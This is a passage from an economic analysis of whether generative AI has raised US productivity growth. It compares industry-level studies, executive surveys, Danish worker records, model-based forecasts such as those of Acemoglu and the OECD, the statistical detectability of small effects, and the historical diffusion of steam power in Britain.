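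Luck then ran the same comparison with a measure of how much each industry had held on to surplus workers through 2021. Growth in hours slowed more after 2022 in industries that had kept more surplus workers, and the relationship is statistically significant. It also holds when Luck adds each AI measure to the regression, while the AI measures still do not predict the slowdown.

This supports the staffing explanation better than the national accounts can, because there is no particular reason to expect a labour-saving technology to cut hours most where firms had been overstaffed. But an industry with unusually many workers in one year will tend to return towards its normal level, so the result may show only that the surplus went away, not that its disappearance explains the whole national pickup. Luck also reports the relationship for hours, not productivity, and an industry that cuts hours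 becomes more productive only if its output falls proportionally less than its hours.

The results for AI have limits too. The six measures share the same data on hours and output, so they are not independent tests. Measures of exposure also track actual use imperfectly, and errors in them would make any real relationship look weaker. Above all, few firms used AI during the period. According to *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok 2026), when the Census Bureau began asking businesses in September 2023, 3.7 percent said they had used AI in the previous two weeks to produce goods or services. The share reached about 10 percent only in late 2025. Luck therefore claims to rule out only effects large enough to move whole industries by 2024. This casts doubt on AI as the cause of a pickup that began in 2022, but it is weak evidence about 2026.

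Firms' survey answers also suggest that AI did not cause the slowdown in hours. Between November 2025 and February 2026, the Census Bureau asked businesses how AI had affected their total employment over the previous six months. According to Tabarrok, 95.7 percent reported no change, 2.3 percent an increase and 2.0 percent a decrease. Some firms may have hired fewer people because of AI without recognizing it as the reason, but if AI had slowed national hours growth by more than a percentage point, clearly more firms would probably have reported decreases than increases.

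### Tests that find a positive relationship

Syverson's essay for the Economic Innovation Group uses data through 2025. He calculates each sector's contribution to national productivity growth by multiplying the sector's productivity growth by its share of hours worked. He then measures how much that contribution rose or fell from its 2007–2019 average to 2019–2025, and compares the change with the share of the sector's firms that used AI in 2025, weighted by employment.

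Sectors that use more AI tended to have larger increases, but with so few sectors Syverson cannot rule out chance. Retail strongly influences the result because its productivity accelerated sharply although few retailers use AI. Without retail, the correlation is more than twice as large and much less likely to be a coincidence. Syverson rightly warns against relying on this version, since dropping the least convenient sector after seeing the data can make almost any pattern look stronger. The dates are also a problem, because three of the six years came before ChatGPT's release and AI use in 2025 cannot have caused growth in 2020.

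In *A New U.S. Productivity Chapter?*, a Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City bulletin, Çakır Melek and Miller (2026) use quarterly data that avoid much of this problem. Across industries, each additional percentage point in the share of firms using AI was associated with about 0.2 percentage points faster annual productivity growth from late 2023 to mid-2025. Differences in AI use accounted for 19 percent of the variation in growth, but only 3 percent of the variation in how much each industry's contribution to national growth had changed since the 2010s. For example, manufacturing's contribution rose more than the information sector's, even though manufacturing used less AI.

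The 0.2-point relationship is too strong to be mainly an effect of AI. If about 7 percent of firms used AI over those months, the relationship would imply that AI added 1.4 points a year to national productivity growth, slightly more than the entire increase in the data, from 1.2 to 2.5 percent. A more likely explanation is that industries with fast productivity growth also tend to adopt new tools early. The relationship almost disappears in the comparison of changes since the 2010s, which removes much of that difference between industries. But that comparison also depends on the size of each industry, which would weaken any link with AI use.

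Çakır Melek and Miller also find that recent growth has come from fewer industries than in the 2010s. The industries with the lowest contributions, which together make up about 64 percent of the economy, added nothing on balance. Early adopters of AI pulling ahead would produce this pattern, but so would a few industries having good years for other reasons. The four largest contributors (retail, information, professional services and real estate) had also led in the 2010s.

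Researchers at the St. Louis Fed measured AI use by the working time that people say generative AI saves them, instead of by the share of firms using it. SmartBrief's *AI's productivity is finally hitting the real economy* reports that in industries where time savings were one percentage point higher, productivity growth was 2.7 points faster relative to its pre-pandemic trend. The correlation was 0.32. But saving 1 percent of working hours can raise output per hour by only about 1 percent, so time savings can directly explain less than half of the difference.

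Education may explain some of the rest. *Industry-Level Growth, AI Use and the U.S. Postpandemic Recovery* (Bass and Leukhina, 2025) found that productivity grew faster in industries with more college-educated workers and in industries that use more AI. These are largely the same industries, since AI use is highest in knowledge-intensive sectors. A small effect of AI could contribute to all these correlations, but none of them isolates it.

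### What executives report

Surveys of individual firms avoid the problem of having too few industries. For *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives about AI's effects between November 2025 and January 2026. The executives, mostly chief executives and finance directors, were in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia. Central banks run three of the four national surveys, which helps persuade executives to answer without payment.

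On average, 69 percent of the firms used AI, ranging from 59 percent in Australia to 78 percent in the United States. AI was broadly defined to include robots, autonomous vehicles and the use of machine learning to process data. The most common use was generating text with large language models, at 41 percent of firms. The executives used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week, and 28 percent did not use it at all.

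The researchers also asked executives how AI had affected sales per employee over the past three years. Executives could choose no effect, a rise or fall of less than 5 percent, or a rise or fall of more than 5 percent. Across the four countries, 89 percent chose no effect. A February version of the paper reported this as "over 80%" of firms. Yotzov and colleagues counted small changes as 2.5 percent and large ones as 7.5 percent, and estimated an average gain of 0.29 percent over three years, or about 0.1 percent a year.

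Slow adoption cannot explain much of this result if 69 percent of firms already use AI. Even if those firms made all the gains, their average would be only about 0.4 percent over three years, so extending the same kind of use to every firm would add little. Reported gains were also small in the industries that use AI most, averaging 0.8 percent among British firms in information and communications and 0.5 percent among those in professional and scientific services.

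Executives expect AI to raise productivity more over the next three years, by 1.4 percent on average and by 2.3 percent in the United States. The American forecast equals almost 0.8 percentage points a year, about as much as the whole rise in national productivity growth since 2019. The average depends heavily on an optimistic minority, since 60 percent of executives across the four countries expect no effect and 12 percent expect a gain of more than 5 percent. Employees in the United States expect a gain of about 0.9 percent.

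Yotzov and colleagues defend these forecasts by showing that executives predict their firms' sales and employment fairly well. In the British data, firms that had forecast 10 points more sales growth than others later achieved about 5 points more. The forecasts are therefore informative, but they overstate the differences between firms. Predicting the effect of AI is also harder than predicting sales. Firms eventually learn their sales but may never learn how much of them they owed to AI, so executives get little chance to improve their guesses.

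### Whether executives could notice a gain of 1 or 2 percent

Executives who reported "no effect" might simply not have noticed one. In *The Impact of Generative AI on Work Productivity*, Bick, Blandin and Deming (2025) estimated from a November 2024 survey that workers who used generative AI saved 5.4 percent of their working hours. This suggests an average productivity gain of about 1.1 percent across the whole workforce, including those who did not use it.

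An executive would struggle to find a gain of that size in a firm's accounts. In a company with 100 employees and annual sales of $20 million, 1.1 percent is $220,000, or roughly one employee's share of sales. A price rise, or winning or losing a single customer, could easily hide it. Executives might see that staff finish some jobs sooner, but they would have to guess whether the saved time had increased sales.

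The possible error is large compared with the reported average. If every firm that reported no effect had in fact gained 1 percent, the true average would be about 1.2 percent over three years, four times the published estimate. If each had gained 2 percent, the average would be about 2.1 percent, or 0.7 points a year, which would add substantially to national growth. That case is extreme, because nearly nine in ten executives would have to have missed a real gain, but the survey cannot exclude an average between the published estimate and 2.1 percent.

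Almost all executives would notice a gain of 10 percent or more, however, because they could serve the same customers with a tenth fewer staff, or many more customers with the same staff. The survey is therefore strong evidence that AI had not transformed the typical firm by the end of 2025.

Executives may also overestimate the gains. In May, Fortune (2026) reported on Federal Reserve research in which executives perceived larger productivity gains than their companies' revenue and similar indicators showed. The researchers thought the extra output might appear later. If the executives were mistaken, even 0.29 percent could be too high.

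### How many firms use AI

People who blame slow adoption for the small effects usually cite the Census Bureau, whose figures are much lower than those in the executive survey. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a chart of the Bureau's data, shows that the share of American businesses that had used AI in the previous two weeks rose from 17.3 percent in the first half of November 2025 to 24.6 percent by early October 2026.

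The longer-term trend is easy to misread because the Bureau has changed its question. Until November 2025 it asked about AI use in "producing goods or services". It then began asking about use in any business function, which immediately raised the reported rate from about 10 to about 18 percent. *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026) describes a further change on 19 October 2026, when the Bureau replaced "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" to comply with an executive order. Answers collected since then may not be comparable with earlier ones either.

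Willison also recalculated a chart from September 2025 that had appeared to show large companies using less AI. Under the broader question, use among firms with at least 250 employees rose from about 30 percent in February 2026 to 40.7 percent in October. Among firms with one to four employees, it was 23.3 percent.

Other surveys from late 2025 give very different rates for the United States. The two Census figures in the table come from *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026), the figure for workers comes from *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), and the last row comes from the survey by Yotzov and colleagues.

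| What the figure counts | Period | Percent |
|---|---|---|
| Firms that used AI in the past two weeks | November 2025 – January 2026 | 18 |
| The same, weighted by employment | November 2025 – January 2026 | 32 |
| Workers who use generative AI for work | November 2025 | 41 |
| Firms that use any AI technology on a list, weighted by employment | November 2025 | 78 |

Most firms are very small, so the 18 percent mainly describes businesses with few staff. The weighted figure of 32 percent is more relevant to national productivity, because it counts a firm with a thousand employees a hundred times as heavily as a firm with ten. Much of the remaining gap between 32 and 78 percent probably comes from differences in the survey questions. An executive who sees robots and machine learning on a list may report technology the firm has used for years. Workers may also use chatbots without their employers'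 knowledge.

Payment records are also hard to interpret. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that more than half of businesses paid for AI in September 2026. Benaich points out in *AI adoption in 2026* (2026) that the underlying figure, 55.9 percent, covers only businesses in the transaction data of Ramp, a corporate card company. Ramp's customers are probably keener on new software than the average firm.

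### How intensively people use it

*AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption*, an Economist article reprinted in The Nightly, explains that AI's effect on productivity depends on how widely firms adopt it, how intensively they use it, and how much it improves each task. Adoption rates measure only how widely firms adopt AI. They count a firm as a user whether one employee occasionally drafts an email with a chatbot or the whole company has reorganised around AI.

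In the most detailed data, workers still used AI for only a small share of their hours. Bick and colleagues estimate in a St. Louis Fed article that generative AI assisted between 1.3 and 5.4 percent of all American working hours in November 2024. A year later, employees surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues used it for an average of 1.8 hours a week, or 4.5 percent of a 40-hour week. At that level of use, AI would have to raise productivity enormously during those hours to transform a firm.

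Use is growing quickly from this low base. Among British executives, average use rose from 0.9 to 1.4 hours a week in less than a year, and the share who did not use AI fell from 45 to 25 percent. If use kept growing by half each year, 1.5 hours would become about 5 hours in three years. Hours of use may also become a worse measure of AI's role. Carollo and colleagues note that new models can complete increasingly long software tasks, and someone who spends ten minutes giving instructions may get several hours' worth of work.

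### Narayanan and Kapoor on slow diffusion

The best-known case for slow diffusion is the 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology" by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton. They distinguish between progress in AI methods, the development of useful products, and the spread of those products through the economy. Methods can improve within months, but a hospital or bank that wants to rely on them has to redesign jobs, retrain staff, decide who is responsible for mistakes and satisfy its regulators. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the pace of these changes limits AI's economic effects, so better models alone will not bring those effects much sooner. They expect diffusion to be slowest where errors are dangerous.

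They also reject comparisons that make generative AI seem to have spread unusually fast. Trying a chatbot costs almost nothing, whereas buying a personal computer in the 1980s was expensive, so counting users exaggerates how far AI has changed work. The low share of working hours supports this argument. Federal Reserve economists reached a similar view in a paper reported by Fortune (2025), calling diffusion "the main hurdle".

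Yet uptake has been fast even by measures that require some commitment from employers. In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) surveyed 25,000 Danish workers at 7,000 workplaces in late 2024, in 11 occupations that chatbots are especially likely to affect, such as software development, accounting and teaching. Two years after ChatGPT's release, about 43 percent of employers encouraged staff to use chatbots and 6 percent banned them. Where employers encouraged use, bought a company chatbot and provided training, 93 percent of workers had used a chatbot for work and 28 percent did so daily.

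American firms have also adopted AI about as fast as they expected. At the start of 2025, about 9 percent expected to use it within six months, and about 9 percent were using it by the end of June, according to an April note from the Federal Reserve (2026). The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that the expected share was 20 to 23 percent between December 2025 and May 2026. The actual rate in early October was slightly above that range. If unforeseen obstacles were holding firms back, more of them would probably have fallen short of their own expectations.

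Much of the disagreement is about which stage to measure. People have started using AI very quickly, but most still use it lightly, and Narayanan and Kapoor are mainly concerned with the reorganisation that comes afterwards. Some reorganisation had already begun in Denmark, where between 8 and 17 percent of chatbot users had taken on entirely new tasks, depending on whether their employers supported the tools. About 35 percent of these AI-related tasks involved reviewing AI output or handling ethics and compliance, which fits Frey's argument that checking uses up some of the time saved.

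### What happened to heavy users in Denmark

If light use were the only reason for small effects, heavy users should already show large ones. Humlum and Vestergaard could test part of this because they linked their survey to official Danish records of each worker's pay and hours. They used a difference-in-differences design, which compares the change in outcomes after November 2022 for workers who used chatbots with the change for similar workers who did not.

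Comparing changes over time matters because workers and firms that use AI may have differed from others before they adopted it. Workers who used chatbots with their employers' encouragement earned about 9 percent more than comparable non-users, but they had also earned more before ChatGPT existed. Similarly, Yotzov and colleagues find that more productive British firms are more likely to use AI, but those firms may have been better run to begin with.

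After allowing for earlier differences, Humlum and Vestergaard find no effect of chatbots on average earnings or recorded hours by December 2024, and rule out effects larger than 2 percent. They also find no effect among people who used chatbots daily or said they saved more than an hour a day. Total employment and employment of young workers changed no differently at workplaces that encouraged chatbots than at other workplaces. Users were more likely to have changed occupation, often moving to better-paid work, but too few did so to raise average earnings.

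These results count against the idea that AI had let Danish employers cut staff or hours by 2024, but they are much weaker evidence about productivity. An employee who gets more done in the same hours for the same pay raises the firm's output per hour without changing anything in the study's data. An earlier version of the study (Humlum and Vestergaard 2025) estimated an average time saving of only 3 percent. If employers passed on half of that as higher pay, the 1.5 percent rise in earnings would still be within the study's margin of error.

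Eighty-five percent of users said they spent at least some of the time they saved on other work. If that work was valuable, it should have raised their firms' sales or the quality of what they produce. Humlum and Vestergaard could not check this because their data on firms' revenue end in 2022. Linking later revenue records to the same survey would show whether output per hour rose more at the workplaces that adopted chatbots.

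## How large an effect the aggregate figures should show by now

Controlled studies of AI at work have often found large gains, while surveys of executives and Danish pay records pointed to small ones. Both findings can be right, because even a large gain on a few tasks adds little to a country's total output. Whether slow growth is surprising depends on how much AI could have added to national productivity so far, and on whether official statistics could detect an effect of that size.

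### What controlled studies have found

The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond followed 5,172 customer-support agents at a large American software company. The company introduced an AI assistant gradually, so they could compare agents who had it with agents who did not have it yet. Hazan (2026) reports in *Does AI Really Boost Productivity?* that the assistant raised the number of problems agents resolved per hour by 14 percent on average. New and less skilled agents improved by 35 percent, and the most experienced agents hardly improved.

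In an experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group, some worked with GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023. On work within the model's ability, they completed 12.2 percent more tasks than consultants without AI, worked 25.1 percent faster and produced work of 40 percent higher quality. On tasks beyond its ability, they were 19 percent less likely to reach a correct solution, Hazan reports. The overall effect on a consultant's output therefore depends on how often such tasks come up and how well consultants recognise them.

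SmartBrief describes three field experiments at Microsoft, Accenture and a large manufacturer, in which programmers with the coding assistant GitHub Copilot submitted about 26 percent more code changes a week. The OECD economists Filippucci, Gal and Schief list a standard error of about 10 percentage points for that estimate in their *Supplemental Appendix* to “Aggregate Productivity Gains from AI”, so the true effect could plausibly lie between 6 and 46 percent. More code changes also do not necessarily mean more useful software.

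Across seven workplace and online studies, Filippucci and colleagues find an average gain of 37 percent, or 31 percent without the three studies of coding, though they note that the studies use different units. In one experiment, American professionals using ChatGPT finished writing tasks in 40 percent less time, which would let them write 67 percent more documents per hour, because 1 ÷ 0.6 is about 1.67. A firm gets that 67 percent increase only if it has a use for more documents. Otherwise, it saves 40 percent of the writing time.

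### Hulten's theorem and Acemoglu's estimate

Economists usually convert such results into a national figure with Hulten's theorem. Under the theorem, a productivity gain in one activity raises economy-wide TFP by the size of the gain times the activity's share of the economy.

In an imaginary country with an annual income of $100 billion, businesses spend $2 billion on customer support. If AI cuts that cost by 20 percent, they can provide the same support with $400 million less labour and equipment. Those resources can produce about $400 million of something else, so national output rises by about 0.4 percent. Even if customer support became free, output would rise by only about 2 percent.

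The theorem assumes that markets are competitive, so that an input's price reflects what it could produce elsewhere. It is also an approximation that holds only for small changes. When an activity becomes much cheaper, its share of spending can shrink, so further improvements in it add less. The theorem does not predict how long firms will take to adopt the technology or to find other uses for the labour they save.

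Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, applies the theorem to AI in four steps:

1. Tasks that AI could speed up considerably account for about 20 percent of GDP.
2. Using AI will be profitable within ten years for 23 percent of those tasks. Multiplying the two gives 4.6 percent of GDP.
3. AI cuts labour costs on the affected tasks by 27 percent, the average of 14 percent in the customer-support study and 40 percent in the writing experiment.
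4. Labour accounts for 53.5 percent of the cost of those tasks, so their total cost falls by about 14.4 percent.

Multiplying 4.6 percent by 14.4 percent gives a TFP gain of about 0.66 percent over ten years, or 0.07 percentage points a year. Acemoglu also gives a lower estimate of 0.53 percent, which accounts for tasks that are harder for AI to learn than those in the experiments. If either estimate is right, AI could be useful to millions of people without visibly changing national productivity growth.

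### Why other economists get much larger figures

In *AI and Growth*, Aghion and Bunel (2024) use the same formula as Acemoglu and get 0.68 points a year, about ten times his 0.07. The table starts with Acemoglu's inputs and replaces them one at a time with Aghion and Bunel's. Both sets of inputs come from the MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*.

| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | TFP gain after the change (points a year) |
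|---|---|---|---|
| Share of GDP in tasks that AI could help with | 20% | 60% | 0.20 |
| Share of those tasks where AI will be profitable | 23% | 50% | 0.43 |
| Saving in labour costs | 27% | 40% | 0.64 |
| Labour's share of costs | 53.5% | 57% | 0.68 |

The estimates differ mainly because they assume different shares of tasks that AI could help with. Acemoglu's 20 percent comes from a study that rated individual tasks by whether a language model could make them much faster. Aghion and Bunel's 60 percent comes from a study of the abilities that jobs require, which defines the share much more broadly. The broader definition probably includes many tasks where AI helps only a little, so applying the savings from tasks that suit AI well to all of them is likely to overstate the total.

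Aghion and Bunel have a stronger case on profitability. Acemoglu's 23 percent comes from computer vision research that estimated how many visual tasks would be worth automating at the prices of the time. Applying it to the next ten years assumes that AI will not become cheaper. If costs fall by 22 percent a year, as computing prices had recently been doing, the same research implies that about half of those tasks will be worth automating within ten years. It is uncertain whether language models will follow the same path as computer vision.

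The estimates of cost savings differ mainly because of one experiment, in which programmers finished a task in 56 percent less time. Acemoglu leaves it out because the task was narrowly defined, while Aghion and Bunel include it. They also credit the customer-support assistant with a gain of about 25 percent, the level agents reached after a few months, instead of the 14 percent in the first month. With the lowest and highest inputs they consider plausible, the formula gives from 0.07 to 1.24 points a year. Published forecasts therefore differ mostly because of judgements about inputs, and past productivity growth provides little evidence for settling them.

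### The OECD estimates

OECD economists have produced several estimates between these extremes. In *Miracle or Myth?*, Filippucci, Gal and Schief (2024) estimate that AI will add 0.25 to 0.6 points a year to TFP growth over ten years, and 0.4 to 0.9 points to labour productivity growth. The second range is higher because a more productive economy attracts more investment, which gives workers more equipment. If labour earns 65 percent of income, each point of TFP growth eventually supports about 1.5 points of labour productivity growth, roughly the ratio between the two ranges. Published forecasts disagree partly because some measure TFP and others measure labour productivity.

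The method multiplies the gain on a task by the share of tasks that AI can help with and by the share of firms that adopt it. Filippucci, Gal and colleagues (2025), in *Macroeconomic productivity gains from Artificial Intelligence in G7 economies*, assume a gain of 30 percent per task. They project that 30 to 60 percent of American firms will use AI in core business functions by 2034. AI can help with 50 to 80 percent of tasks in finance, software and professional services, but only 10 to 30 percent in farming, mining and construction. If the national adoption rates applied to finance, its productivity would rise by between 4.5 percent (0.30 × 0.50 × 0.30) and 14.4 percent (0.30 × 0.80 × 0.60) over the decade.

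The OECD economists apply the 30 percent saving to all costs, while Acemoglu applies the saving only to labour costs. This difference alone nearly doubles the OECD result. They argue that someone who finishes sooner also frees a desk and a computer. This is reasonable for office equipment, but less so for assets whose use does not depend on how fast people work.

The G7 study projects that AI will add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth in the United States and the United Kingdom. The projection is lowest if AI spreads as slowly as electricity did and can do no more than the language models of 2023, and highest if it spreads as fast as mobile phones did and works with additional software built around those models. *Aggregate Productivity Gains from Artificial Intelligence* (Filippucci, Gal and Schief, 2026) examines 65 American industries and finds that AI could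 add up to 0.9 percentage points a year to TFP growth.

### Inputs that have become outdated

All these forecasts rely on evidence about old AI systems. Acemoglu and the OECD economists use ratings of what language models could do in 2023. None of the seven studies in the OECD review ran beyond December 2023, and the customer-support agents were using an assistant from 2020 and 2021. More capable models should increase both the number of tasks AI can help with and the average saving.

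Surveys of actual use also suggest that Acemoglu's 20 percent is too low for the share of tasks AI can help with. The St. Louis Fed's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026) reports that for more than 40 percent of job tasks, at least a fifth of the people who perform the task use AI for it. But the share of tasks for which at least half of them use it is less than 3 percent. AI is therefore useful for a much wider range of work than Acemoglu assumed, but most people who do that work still don't use it.

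Acemoglu's ten-year forecast of 4.6 percent of tasks also looks low beside data on working hours. According to the Economist article that The Nightly reprinted, the share of American working hours involving generative AI rose from 4.1 percent in late 2024 to 5.7 percent by mid-2025. The comparison is rough, since an hour can count as involving AI even if the worker asks a chatbot only one question.

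Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) provide more recent inputs in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, a working paper from the Anthropic Institute. The institute is part of the company that makes Claude, and some of the inputs come from records of how people use Claude. They estimate that in mid-2026 AI affects 14 percent of the economy's tasks, and that people use it for about 10 percent of the work within those tasks. They assume that it raises productivity in that work by 35 to 57 percent (0.30 to 0.45 in logarithms). With a labour share of 60 percent, multiplying these numbers gives a TFP gain of about 0.25 to 0.4 percent so far.

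On these inputs, AI has already delivered about half of the gain that Acemoglu expected over ten years. This suggests that his forecast will prove too low unless AI use stops spreading, but it does not imply that the effect is already large. The most optimistic evidence, an analysis of conversations with Claude, estimated a gain of 1.6 in logarithms, meaning that people finished tasks about five times as fast. Korinek and colleagues assume roughly a quarter of that logarithmic gain. Some discount is sensible, because conversation records do not show how long users later spent checking the answers.

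### How much AI may have added so far

If the gains arrived evenly from mid-2024, Acemoglu's forecast would imply a TFP gain of less than 0.2 percent by the end of 2026, *Miracle or Myth?* 0.6 to 1.5 percent, and Aghion and Bunel's main estimate 1.7 percent. But technologies usually spread slowly at first and then faster, so the early gains should be smaller than these figures. American output per hour is now 5 percent above its old trend, a much larger difference than even the highest of these estimates.

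The effect can also be estimated from how much people use AI. The Economist combines the increase in hours spent with AI with the efficiency gain during those hours, and estimates that AI added 0.25 to 0.5 percentage points to productivity growth over the past year. By its figures, the share of hours spent with AI rose by 1.6 percentage points, and a review of studies in real workplaces found efficiency gains of 15 to 30 percent. Multiplying the two gives 0.24 to 0.48 points. The Economist considers its estimate almost certainly too high, because it assumes that workers turn all the time they save into equally valuable output.

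Surveys that ask workers directly about time savings give larger totals. The St. Louis Fed estimated a productivity gain of 1.1 percent by late 2024. That would be more than a quarter of all productivity growth in 2023 (1.6 percent) and 2024 (2.3 percent), a large share for a technology that most people were not using at work, though Fortune (2026) calls the gain modest. Using survey data from early 2025, the same researchers raised the estimate to 1.3 percent since ChatGPT's release, according to SmartBrief.

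*The State of Generative AI Adoption in 2025* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2025) also compares the time workers reported saving with generative AI to official productivity statistics. Labour productivity grew at an annual rate of 2.16 percent between late 2022 and mid-2025, compared with 1.43 percent from 2015 to 2019. Over two and a half years, the difference added up to about 1.9 percent. That figure includes extra growth from all causes, and AI could account for two thirds of it only if workers turned all the time they reported saving into output. The figure also depends on the comparison period. Measured against the average annual growth of 2.2 percent since 1947, there was no extra growth.

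Jason Furman estimates an effect of about half a point since 2019, which is less than half the estimate based on time savings. The executives' reports imply 0.29 percent over three years. Most estimates of AI's total effect so far therefore fall between about 0.25 and 1.3 percent. The higher estimates mostly come from asking workers how much time they save, and the lower ones from asking managers about sales or assuming that people use AI for only a small part of each task.

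Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues (2026), in *AI as an Innovation in the Method of Innovation*, reach a much higher figure with growth accounting. They find that software and software research contributed one percentage point of the 2 percent average annual growth in American labour productivity from 2017 to 2024, and conclude that AI is already materially affecting official figures. But most of that period came before ChatGPT, and the total includes ordinary software. Growth accounting also generally assumes that an investment earns a normal return, whether or not it turns out to be useful. The estimate is therefore better evidence about the importance of software in general than about recent AI.

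### Why saved time may not become output

An employee who finishes a report an hour early may start another task, take a longer break or spend the hour improving the report. Only the first reliably raises measured output, though not by much if the extra task has little value. A better report may please a client without raising the price. Other people's schedules can also limit the gain, since a lawyer who drafts a contract in half the time may still wait a week for the other side to reply.

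Some of the time AI saves also goes to checking its output. Hazan cites research by the software company Workday in which reviewing and correcting took up 37 to 40 percent of the time saved. The St. Louis Fed estimates that AI saves 1.6 percent of all working hours. If that estimate leaves out checking, the true saving would be about 1 percent. But some survey respondents may already have allowed for checking, and subtracting it again would then understate the gain.

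AI can lower a firm's productivity for a while. Furman told 冯 that some firms have hired many people to explore how to use AI but have not yet worked out how, so their hours have risen without a rise in output. Most firms are not yet using AI on a large scale, and perhaps a tenth have achieved substantial gains. If all firms were the same size, and a tenth raised output per hour by 8 percent while another tenth lost 3 percent and the rest stayed the same, the national gain would be only 0.5 percent. The average gain can therefore be small even if some firms have gained a lot, though it would also be small if none had.

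Worker surveys can miss gains too. When a firm automates a task completely, no employee is left to report time savings on it. As AI systems do more work without supervision, estimates based on time savings will probably become less reliable, and records of firms' output and hours will matter more.

### What official statistics could detect

Productivity growth varies a lot from year to year for reasons unrelated to technology. In 2025, American output grew about 2 percentage points faster than employment, which seemed to suggest a productivity boom. But The Economist points out that the gap has been at least that large in nearly a third of years since 1950.

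How long an effect takes to stand out depends on its size relative to these fluctuations. For illustration, let annual productivity growth vary around a known average with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, and let each year be independent of the others. The average over several years is then more reliable than the figure for one year, because good and bad years partly cancel out. Its standard error, the typical size of the remaining chance variation, is 1.5 divided by the square root of the number of years. A common rule is to take a change seriously once it is at least two standard errors from zero, which gives:

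years needed = (2 × standard deviation ÷ rise in growth)²

A rise of 0.3 points would take (3 ÷ 0.3)², or 100, years to show. A rise of 5 points would show within a year. The standard deviation of 1.5 points is an assumption, so the table also gives results for 1 and 2 points. The 1.5-point rise in the fourth row is roughly the increase in annual labour productivity growth that Goldman Sachs economists forecast in 2023, according to Korinek and colleagues.

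| Rise in annual growth (points) | Years needed if the standard deviation is 1 | 1.5 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.07 (Acemoglu) | about 800 | about 1,800 | about 3,300 |
| 0.3 | 44 | 100 | 178 |
| 0.68 (Aghion and Bunel) | 9 | 19 | 35 |
| 1.5 (Goldman Sachs) | 2 | 4 | 7 |
| 5 | less than 1 | less than 1 | less than 1 |

In some ways these figures are too optimistic. After 100 years, a true rise of 0.3 points would have only an even chance of passing the test, because random variation could still hide it. Raising that chance to 80 percent would take about 200 years. The normal average is also unknown and has to be estimated. If economists estimate it from the twelve years between 2007 and 2019, the standard error is about 0.43 points, and a rise of less than about 0.87 points might never stand out from that period, however long they waited.

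The assumption that years are independent, by contrast, overstates how long a rise in growth would take to detect. Productivity often falls below its trend in one year and recovers in the next, for example when firms keep surplus staff and later let them go. If all fluctuations were temporary, errors would not accumulate, and a rise of 0.3 points would stand out after about 10 years instead of 100. Real fluctuations are probably a mix of temporary and lasting ones.

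ChatGPT has been available for about four years. Over that time, the smallest detectable rise in annual growth above a known average ranges from 0.75 percentage points, if fluctuations are entirely temporary, to 1.5 points, if years are independent. The estimates of AI's effect so far are all below this range. The largest, 1.3 percent over two and a half years, is about 0.5 points a year. National figures therefore can't yet confirm or rule out an effect of the size that most of these economists describe.

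Slow growth is strong evidence against an AI-driven explosion in growth that has already begun, but almost no evidence against a modest contribution from AI. Output per hour rose by 2.4 percent over the year to the third quarter of 2026. If growth normally averages 1.5 percent with a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points, that result is about 35 times as likely if AI added nothing as if it added 5 points. Someone who had considered those two possibilities equally likely should now give the explosion a probability of about 3 percent, provided that official output would have recorded such a gain. But the same result is only slightly more likely if AI added 0.3 points than if it added nothing, so it barely helps distinguish a modest effect from none.

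Slow growth so far is also weak evidence about the next few years. Korinek and colleagues describe three scenarios in which AI raises measured TFP by 0.7, 3.1 or 13.4 percent by 2030. All three start from the same level of AI use in mid-2026, and before then they differ by only a few tenths of a percent of GDP. They diverge almost entirely after 2027, so even someone with perfect GDP figures for 2026 could not tell which of the three was under way.

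## How long earlier technologies took to appear in the statistics

A few years of slow growth cannot show what AI will do next, so both sides of the debate look to history. Steam, electricity and the computer all changed how people worked, but each took decades after its first commercial use to have a large effect on national productivity. Economists reconstructed the figures for steam and electricity long afterwards, so only the computer's case shows how well people can read the statistics while the change is happening.

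### Steam in Britain

James Watt patented his improved steam engine in 1769, and many popular histories treat it as the driving force of Britain's industrial revolution. In *Steam as a General Purpose Technology*, the economic historian Nicholas Crafts (2003) estimates how much steam added to British labour productivity, counting both capital deepening and the savings from cheaper steam power.

Between 1800 and 1830, steam horsepower per worker grew by 3.9 percent a year, but steam engines earned only about 0.4 percent of national income. This capital deepening therefore added less than 0.02 percentage points a year to growth in output per worker.

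Crafts calculates the savings by comparing the cost of steam power in 1870 and 1910. At 1900 prices, one horsepower cost a Lancashire textile mill about £7.90 a year in 1870 and £4.00 in 1910. Britain had about 9.7 million steam horsepower by 1910, so the saving was nearly £38 million, or 1.8 percent of GDP. Spread over 40 years, that is about 0.05 percentage points a year. Crafts treats railways in a similar way.

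| Period | Stationary engines (points a year) | Railways | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.01 | – | 0.01 |
| 1800–1830 | 0.02 | – | 0.02 |
| 1830–1850 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 1850–1870 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| 1870–1910 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.21 |

Steam added almost nothing to British labour productivity growth before 1830, when Watt's patent was already 60 years old. Crafts's accounts for the whole economy imply that productivity rose by a little over 1 percent a year between 1831 and 1873, so even at its peak steam supplied only about a third of the growth.

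Steam power was slow to appear in the statistics largely because early engines were inefficient. Watt's low-pressure engines burned about 12.5 pounds of coal to do the work that a high-pressure engine did with 5 pounds by the mid-nineteenth century. High-pressure engines did not pay in textile mills until better boilers arrived in the early 1840s, and water power remained cheaper for many purposes. Steam did not supply as much power as water until 1830. As late as 1870, mining and cotton used almost half of all steam power.

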